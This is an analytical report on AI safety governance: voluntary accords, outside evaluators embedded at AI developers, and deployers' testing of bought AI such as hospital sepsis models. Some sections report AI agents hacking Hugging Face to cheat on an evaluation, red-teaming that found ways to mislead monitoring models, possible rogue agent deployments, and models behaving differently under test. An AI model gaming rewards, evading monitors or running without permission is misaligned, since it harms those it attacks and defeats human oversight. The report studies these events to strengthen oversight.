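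Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

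It originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to several, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

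The wording leaves some doubt about who will monitor the models. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to create an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety." Stan assigns the monitoring to the internal team, and the auditor would then independently assess that team's work. But the sentence can also mean that the auditor monitors the models. In that case, a company could appoint a small team to receive the auditor's reports, and the accord would have encouraged the kind of outsourcing that leaves a buyer unable to judge what it buys.

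The published terms include no test of whether the internal team is competent. They set no minimum size, no qualifications and no task that the team must be able to perform, and the minimum standards are internal. Two employees who had never evaluated a model could satisfy the December deadline. The accord does create two parties who could choose to test the team, an auditor and a board committee. The auditor could interview team members, as ONR interviews nuclear companies, or give them a report with planted errors, and the committee could ask to see the result.

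### Who checks, and what happens on failure

| Rule | What the organization must keep | Who checks | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK nuclear license | Enough in-house expertise to control safety and to specify, supervise and judge contractors' work | ONR's inspectors | Enforcement in proportion to the breach, up to prosecution |
| EBA outsourcing guidelines | Resources to oversee suppliers, and enough substance to remain a bank | Bank supervisors | Action by the supervisor; a true empty shell could lose its authorization |
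| DORA | Directors with up-to-date knowledge of technology risk | Financial supervisors | Penalties under national law |
| Credit-rating principles | The ability to assess credit without relying on ratings alone | National supervisors | No penalty from the Financial Stability Board |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified evaluation teams, outside evaluators, and assurance to the board | The European Commission's AI Office | Signing is voluntary, but breaches of the AI Act can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
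| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people to oversee high-risk systems | National authorities | Fines, with the same upper limits for large companies |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of safety practices, including any use of outside assessors | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and minimum standards | The company's board committee and its auditor | No announced penalty |

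Only the nuclear rule combines a detailed description of the competence a buyer must have, an outside inspector who examines it, and a serious penalty. That rule applies to a few dozen sites that change slowly, whereas an inspector who visited an AI developer once a year would see a different set of models each time.

### Small firms, and whether the rules work

Banks complained about the burden when EBA consulted on its new guidelines. *Response to EBA CP on the sound management of third party risk* (2025), from the Irish banking federation BPFI, supported the aim but warned of extra compliance work "without commensurate resilience benefits." Another submission, *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the sound management of third-party risk*, opposed covering Class 2 investment firms, a middle category by size, and argued that EBA was exceeding its legal powers, but EBA included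 them anyway. According to TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines*, the draft exempted the smallest investment firms if they had few links to others.

The complaint is partly valid for safety testing. The small in-house team in the bank's make-or-buy calculation cost $0.6 million a year, which is 0.03% of revenue for a bank with $2 billion in revenue but 5% for a credit union with $12 million. That 5% is probably more than the AI agent saves the credit union. A strict rule would then lead it to give up the agent or to write a policy describing competence its staff don't have.

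Exempting small firms, as SB 53 does by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, spares them the cost but doesn't address the danger. A credit union's agent can empty a customer's account just as a large bank's can. ONR instead expects more oversight for riskier work. Under that approach, the credit union could outsource all its testing for an agent that gives out opening hours but would need someone competent before the agent moved money. Ten credit unions could also share the $0.6 million team. Each would pay $60,000 and get about a quarter of one employee's time, though that employee would know each credit union less well.

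Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, a small bank need not analyze every investment in depth, but it should make an assessment that fits the complexity of the product and the size of its holding, or not buy it. The same rule for AI would mean that an organization that cannot judge whether an agent is safe should not deploy it. Many deployers would find that unreasonable, but the harm from a missed failure often falls on customers, who had no say in the decision.

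It is harder to establish whether such rules prevent accidents than whether companies follow them. ONR justifies its guidance partly by pointing to disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon explosion, in which decisions about contractors played a part. These disasters explain why a regulator would want intelligent customers, but they can't be used to measure how many accidents such customers have prevented. The credit-rating principles are the better warning, because regulators checked on firms' progress and found that the ability they most wanted firms to build was the slowest to develop.

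EBA's new guidelines will apply to investment firms just above the size limit but not to similar firms just below it. Researchers could learn more by running the planted-error test on both groups before the guidelines take effect and again after the two-year transition.

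## AI developers: what outside evaluators found and how they are engaged

Anthropic and OpenAI are in a much stronger position than the bank with the customer-service agent. Both had in-house safety teams for years before they let outsiders examine their internal systems, and their researchers helped develop many of the tests that evaluators now use. Outside evaluators' findings at these companies give some idea of what a competent team misses and how well it can judge and act on an outsider's report.

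### Attacks on monitoring and safeguards

David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Anthropic gave him access to internal systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. METR reports that he found several new weaknesses. Some left gaps in what the monitors covered, and others made it possible to mislead the AI models that do the monitoring. Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained. If a model were badly misaligned, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, he expected Anthropic to catch at least some of its attacks within days or weeks, but he thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower.

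Anthropic's staff had evidently missed some of these weaknesses. But they fixed one within a day of hearing about it and were already working on security improvements that Rein expected to make one of his main scenarios unlikely. An Anthropic employee had also started the collaboration. Although the company needed an outsider to find the flaws, its staff knew enough to ask for the search and use the results.

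Rein also tested whether AI models could have done his job. He collected 32 ideas for evading Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked models to tell which were which. The best model got 59% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A human researcher who judged 12 of the ideas got about 90% right. Anthropic therefore could not have replaced Rein with one of its own models in March. Developers have released more capable models since, so the comparison may be out of date.

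OpenAI had a similar experience. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise from October 2026 in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In both cases, outsiders took three weeks to find things that an experienced team had missed, which probably reflects the value of a fresh attacker more than a decline in either team. But neither exercise had a comparison, and an employee freed from all other duties for three weeks might have found just as much.

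Government testers have also found weaknesses. In late 2024, the UK and US AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the US testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. Anthropic's staff almost certainly knew about this weakness, since the same tricks worked on other companies' models. A 2025 case is more informative because the testers found weaknesses that were previously unknown. The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, studied OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, before release and attacked it afterwards. The testers found two weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

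A quick fix is only weak evidence of competence, because many software flaws are easy to repair once someone has pointed them out. Anthropic's response to another government finding is stronger evidence. The company announced in September 2025 that it had restructured part of its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw, so its engineers must have understood why the attack worked.

### Reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

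METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk. These reviews test judgment, since a reviewer can agree with the conclusion and still find the argument poor.

In May 2026, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of a section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development and so contribute to a catastrophe. According to the review, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, had coarse answer options and was questionably framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and each answer in a survey of 16 accounts for about six percentage points.

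METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had given only its verdict, Anthropic would have heard that METR agreed and would not have learned that its survey was faulty.

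A more important criticism in the May review was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. By autumn this had become the main issue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and AP (2026) summarized the result as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

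By then, Anthropic's staff had noticed the problem. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

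The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company seemed to have met it already.

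In this case, the outside evaluators mostly informed the public. Anthropic had already documented the finding, so a contractor that reported only to the company would have told it little new.

In both of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic may have been right both times, but a case in which METR rejected the conclusion would be better evidence of how independent METR is.

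### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, not for money or trade secrets.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes OpenAI's employees scrambling over the summer to understand how its AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company. The breaches were close to a pure novel failure, and neither OpenAI's staff nor any outside evaluator prevented them. METR helped to explain the failure only after the damage, when it briefly investigated in August how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

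Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test could not have caught the problem. Until recently, evaluators often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release, and this failure arose much earlier in development, when only employees could have been watching. The incident supports Apollo Research's case for giving outsiders earlier access, but it also shows how much depended on the in-house team.

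### What outsiders could not do

Limited time and access constrain outside evaluators. Rein had three weeks and estimated that 5 to 20 flaws remained. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

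For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR computing figures, scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

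Evaluators also choose to leave some criticism unpublished. From February to March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make that deployment very hard to shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the compromises in this work. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

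Some safety tests are too demanding for most outside evaluators. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do, OpenAI first retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. METR reviewed the method and recommended changes, but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI explained that these needed infrastructure that is rare outside major AI labs. If OpenAI lost the staff who can run such experiments, it might not find an outside supplier to do the work.

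Cost also limits what outside evaluators can do. Reported costs for work like METR's include about $400,000 in model usage over six days and more than $10 million for a two-month study. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for about seven such two-month studies. Developers often supply the model usage for free, which makes the work affordable but gives them another way to limit it.

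### The arrangements of late 2026

Embedded evaluators are supposed to remove some of these limits. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Later that month, both signed the White House accord, which calls for outside assessment.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders do | Main audience | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
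| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks across the company | The public | Independent assessment |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-team models, assess alignment, test safeguards | Anthropic and the public | Independent assessment in aim, with strong commercial ties |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people look for attempts by models to subvert their developers | The public | Independent assessment |
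| METR at OpenAI | Search a large training run for misbehavior and attack the monitors | OpenAI and the public | Mostly independent assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | The public and a board committee | Independent assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers | Closest to outsourcing |

METR has the widest access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR evaluators can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems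 and the company's own. Anthropic's team still writes the risk reports, so METR's work checks in-house work rather than replacing it.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead it. Anthropic wrote that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility." But the work includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests, which are also the core of what an in-house safety team does. Accenture's results will be a useful second list of weaknesses if Anthropic's employees keep doing all three, but the contract will become outsourcing, even with its terms unchanged, if they gradually leave the routine work to Accenture.

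Accenture would also fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. The fees may be a smaller worry, since even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the resulting $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. A business that has built much of its work around Claude Code would risk more than the fees in a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

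OpenAI's agreements are narrower. The company announced all four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and its task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

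*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week assessment by Transluce, a nonprofit, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the safety team has a chance to act on them, provided someone on the committee can understand them.

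Critics object that this is much less than OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding.

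The rule about conversations may also hurt OpenAI. Von Arx's point was that employees show evaluators their blind spots, but evaluators also do this for employees. Rein's exercise was useful to Anthropic partly because its engineers talked to him for three weeks. Employees who may not chat with an evaluator will learn mainly what appears in the final report. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also let Apollo Research publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it in another way.

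### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will use its own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, even though OpenAI announced it together with the three independent assessments.

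That is mostly right, though OpenAI's employees decide what to do with the findings, so co-sourcing describes it better than full outsourcing. OpenAI has published its own interpretability research, so it already has some of the skill it is buying.

Whether the arrangement weakens OpenAI depends on what its employees learn, which matters less for the other three. Goodfire owns the software. If OpenAI's employees learn only to read its output, they will be like a bank with a monitoring dashboard, and OpenAI would lose the ability to examine its models this way when the agreement ends. If they work alongside Goodfire's researchers and can reproduce some of the analyses with their own tools, they may become more capable than before. Calling the arrangement an assessment makes it easy to forget to plan for this learning, because clients don't usually expect an auditor to train their staff.

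OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic has invested. The Information reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while employees were trying to understand the summer's breaches. The story's title puts the possible price above $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The purchase would have followed Grossman and Hart's advice to own the assets one depends on. But OpenAI's interest would also suggest that its leaders felt short of interpretability skills when they most needed them.

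### The case for more outside work

The case for bringing in more outsiders still stands. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues that a company's own testers cannot cover every use and language. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a system for passing a report on to every developer whose models may share the flaw. Software companies have had similar arrangements for decades. With such a system, a researcher who tricked one company's model could warn five others at once, which in-house teams have little reason to do.

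*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI, argues instead that the public cannot check what developers claim about their safety, and that developers have an obvious interest in giving a favorable account. It proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public information and assigning audits an assurance level, so that readers know how much an audit could have detected. Audits at the lower levels take a limited time and rely on information from the company, while those at the highest level would have to hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's November assessment shows what deeper access can add, since Anthropic's private estimate of its speedup was more alarming than its public one.

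Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors a model, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. An outsider who can only send prompts to a finished model will miss both problems.

All three arguments support adding outside review, and none gives a developer a reason to reduce its own testing. The best objection comes from Cotra (2026), who worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about the loss of control over AI and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Without these, an outsider's verdict rests on judgment that readers can't examine. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports questions about the state of the science and the independence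 of the field. The lack of settled methods also makes it more important for a developer to have employees who can argue with the auditor.

### Few suppliers

METR is involved in three of the arrangements described above, at Anthropic, at OpenAI, and in the assessment of four developers. Its experience at one company helps it at the next, as make-or-buy theory predicts for a supplier with many clients. But if METR overlooks a kind of risk, all of these companies may overlook it too, and a company that wanted a second opinion would have few other evaluators to choose from.

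METR's independence is also disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accounting firm would have to take such ties much more seriously. METR's willingness to publicly call Anthropic's evidence inadequate fairly answers part of this criticism, but not the point about authority.

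Sensitive information can also leak through an outside evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. As six people from METR gain access to Anthropic's internal systems, METR becomes a more attractive target.

Developers and outside evaluators draw on the same small group of experts. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Brundage left OpenAI before founding an institute for AI auditing. With $71 million in new commitments, METR can hire many more such people. If a developer's ten best evaluators left for outside organizations that later assessed it, the public reports about the developer might well improve, because the evaluators would know its systems, but the developer could become worse at understanding and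 acting on those reports. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which protect the assessment's independence but do not replace the people who left.

Meta's purchase of a large stake in Scale AI shows how quickly a shared supplier can become unusable. Scale AI employs people to label the data that developers use to train and test models. It also does safety evaluations, and in early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as its first private evaluator. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale AI could see what its other clients were training their models to do, and a competitor now owned part of it. Reuters reported that Google, its largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year but now intended to leave. OpenAI also stopped using Scale AI,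 though it had begun to phase out the work before the deal. A month later, Scale AI laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff.

The clients could switch because several other companies sell labeled data. A developer that relied on one of a handful of embedded evaluators would find switching much harder, and its evaluator would know more about it than Scale AI knew about its clients. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's other clients would have faced the same choice as Google. A developer with a capable team of its own could at least keep testing while it looked for a replacement.

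### Signs of erosion

No developer clearly shows a loss of competence from outsourcing. Anthropic and OpenAI still run their own evaluations and monitoring, write their own safety arguments and fix what outsiders find. The losses on record have other causes. In 2024, for example, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control much more capable AI, after its two leaders resigned.

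Even a rapid loss of skill would hardly be visible yet, because METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October 2026 and Transluce started at OpenAI in December. Anyone who wants to notice such a loss in two or three years should start recording certain things now.

| What to record | What would suggest erosion | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the in-house safety team | The team shrinks while spending on outsiders grows | AI models do more of the team's work |
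| Who designs the tests | Employees only arrange access for evaluators who choose everything | Evaluators insist on choosing, for independence |
| Who finds failures first | Outsiders find a growing share | Outsiders have more people and better access |
| How employees respond to findings | They accept every finding without question, or need longer to fix them | The remaining problems are harder |
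| Who leaves | Experienced testers go and the company replaces them with contract managers | Ordinary turnover |

Developers publish little of this in a form that allows comparison. The available evidence about Anthropic is fairly reassuring. Its employees designed the survey that METR criticized, so they were still doing their own studies, though not always well. Anthropic's private estimate of its own speedup was also close to METR's estimate.

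The share of failures that outsiders find first is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it can rise simply when outsiders do more work. Suppose a developer's employees find 60 serious weaknesses in a year, and outsiders find another 15 in 30 person-weeks, or 20% of the total. The next year, the employees again find 60, but the developer lets in more evaluators, who find 60 in 120 person-weeks. The outsiders' share rises to 50%, although the employees are as good as before and the outsiders still find one weakness every two person-weeks. Developers should therefore record the effort on each side as well as the findings.

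A test with planted errors would be better, and Anthropic already has some of the material for one. METR says Rein's exercise produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks, which it expects to help improve the monitoring. Anthropic could mix a few of these into the records its employees review and count how many the employees catch. It would need new attacks each year, since employees would remember the old ones and models would have learned better ones.

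## AI deployers: who tests and monitors bought systems

Unlike the developer, a deployer such as the bank with the customer-service agent usually can't look inside the model or decide when to change it. But the failures most likely to hurt the bank's customers depend on facts the developer doesn't have, so probably nobody will test the agent where the bank uses it unless someone at the bank arranges it.

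The best evidence on how often deployers do such testing comes from hospitals. The US government funds a regular survey on the subject, and hospitals have used predictive models for much longer than banks have used AI agents. These models estimate risks such as a patient falling seriously ill or missing an appointment.

### Hospitals that build models and hospitals that buy them

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analyzed answers from more than 2,400 US hospitals in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test than those that used models supplied with their electronic records system. Nong and her colleagues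 think this is because building and testing a model take similar skills.

Hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals in chains also tested more, so money may explain why some hospitals both build their own models and test them. A small hospital that buys its models has probably never employed anyone who could test them. The survey is therefore consistent with buyers often lacking competence, but it doesn't show that buying caused them to lose it.

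A later government report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), separates hospitals that test most of their models from those that test only a few.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
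| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least some models after installing them | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after installing them | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most," so the two analyses probably differ mainly in what they count as testing. Either way, hospitals reported more thorough testing in 2024 than a year earlier.

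The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% did not know whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, and 18% did not know whether it monitored them. That leaves only about 3% who said their hospital did no such testing or monitoring. Some hospitals in the "don't know" group may test carefully in a department the respondent never hears from. But an executive who doesn't know whether anyone checks the models would not notice if the checking stopped.

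Chang and colleagues found that customers of Epic, the market leader in records systems, were more likely to test locally than other suppliers' customers, so customers of large suppliers do not always test less. This may be because Epic's customers are larger hospitals with more staff.

The newest survey covers 2025, when hospitals were adopting generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and replies to patients. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 55% had developed some of it themselves, compared with only 29% of those using generative AI. Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" generative AI is usually a modified commercial product, for instance one with instructions written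 by the hospital. About a third of hospitals offered patients a chatbot.

They did not report how many hospitals test these newer tools. If hospitals learn to test AI mainly by building it, the move to generative AI will leave more of them unable to test. Generative AI is also harder to test, because a hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to read an AI-written discharge summary to check whether it is right.

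### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Researchers judge such models by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

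In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Much of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and "not the one that is clinically meaningful." A hospital that accepts a supplier's accuracy figure also accepts the supplier's definition of success, and challenging that definition takes medical knowledge.

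Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 outside tests of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests, combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
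| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Epic, because some of the outside tests covered only patients with cancer or another special group, whose risks can be harder to tell apart. The one test of the end-of-life model on a broad group of older adults gave 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it. Performance also varies widely between hospitals, which the average does not show. Across nine hospitals in one network, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

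Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had improved the model, and outside tests had helped show what was wrong with the first version.

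Local testing still matters for the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first system used the second's setting, it would miss many more patients. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. An alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

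Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have good reasons to keep it, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems. But a hospital can know whether the model works that well for its own patients only if it has tested it on them. Epic's customers could at least choose when to switch. An automatic update would have given these organizations a better model sooner, but it would also have changed their alerts without anyone there choosing a new setting.

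### What cities and companies report

City governments also buy most of their AI. Researchers led by Nari Johnson at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 employees who oversee such purchases in seven US cities. They found that purchasing rules written long before modern AI largely determine which products get a close look and who decides. Departments can obtain free or cheap tools without competitive bidding, and a supplier can add an AI feature to software the city already owns. In both cases, the employees who would have questioned the supplier may never hear about the tool.

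San José and other public agencies now ask suppliers to fill in a standard fact sheet on how they trained and tested a system. The fact sheet gives a small city questions it might not have thought to ask, but someone still has to recognize an evasive answer. Nineteen interviews can show how a purchase escapes review, but they can't establish how often this happens.

*The Watchtower Imperative* reports that under half of companies monitor their AI systems in use, and that only 9% of small firms do. These figures come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), whose 351 respondents were recruited through two newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, so they don't represent companies in general. The survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, also published one of the newsletters. It calls itself "the healthcare AI governance company" in *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical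 Gaps* (2025), so it benefits if companies think they have a governance problem.

The 9% figure is especially weak because it represents about ten people, out of roughly 112 respondents at small firms. Further down the same page, Gradient Flow also gives the share of small firms that monitor as 29%, without explaining the difference.

The 48% for all companies is also hard to interpret, because only 30% had generative AI in production. Some of the companies that did not monitor AI may have had none to monitor. Others have since reversed the figure's meaning. IoT For All writes that 48% of organizations don't monitor their systems and that the number "drops to a staggering 9%" among small firms, which would make small firms the most likely to monitor.

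Another survey, of 412 people, comes from AuditBoard, which sells risk-management software. HRD's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* reports that 90% were confident they could monitor AI tools that employees use without approval, but only 67% formally assessed the risks of AI from outside suppliers. The gap suggests overconfidence, although a company could monitor its employees' tools well and still fail to assess its suppliers' AI.

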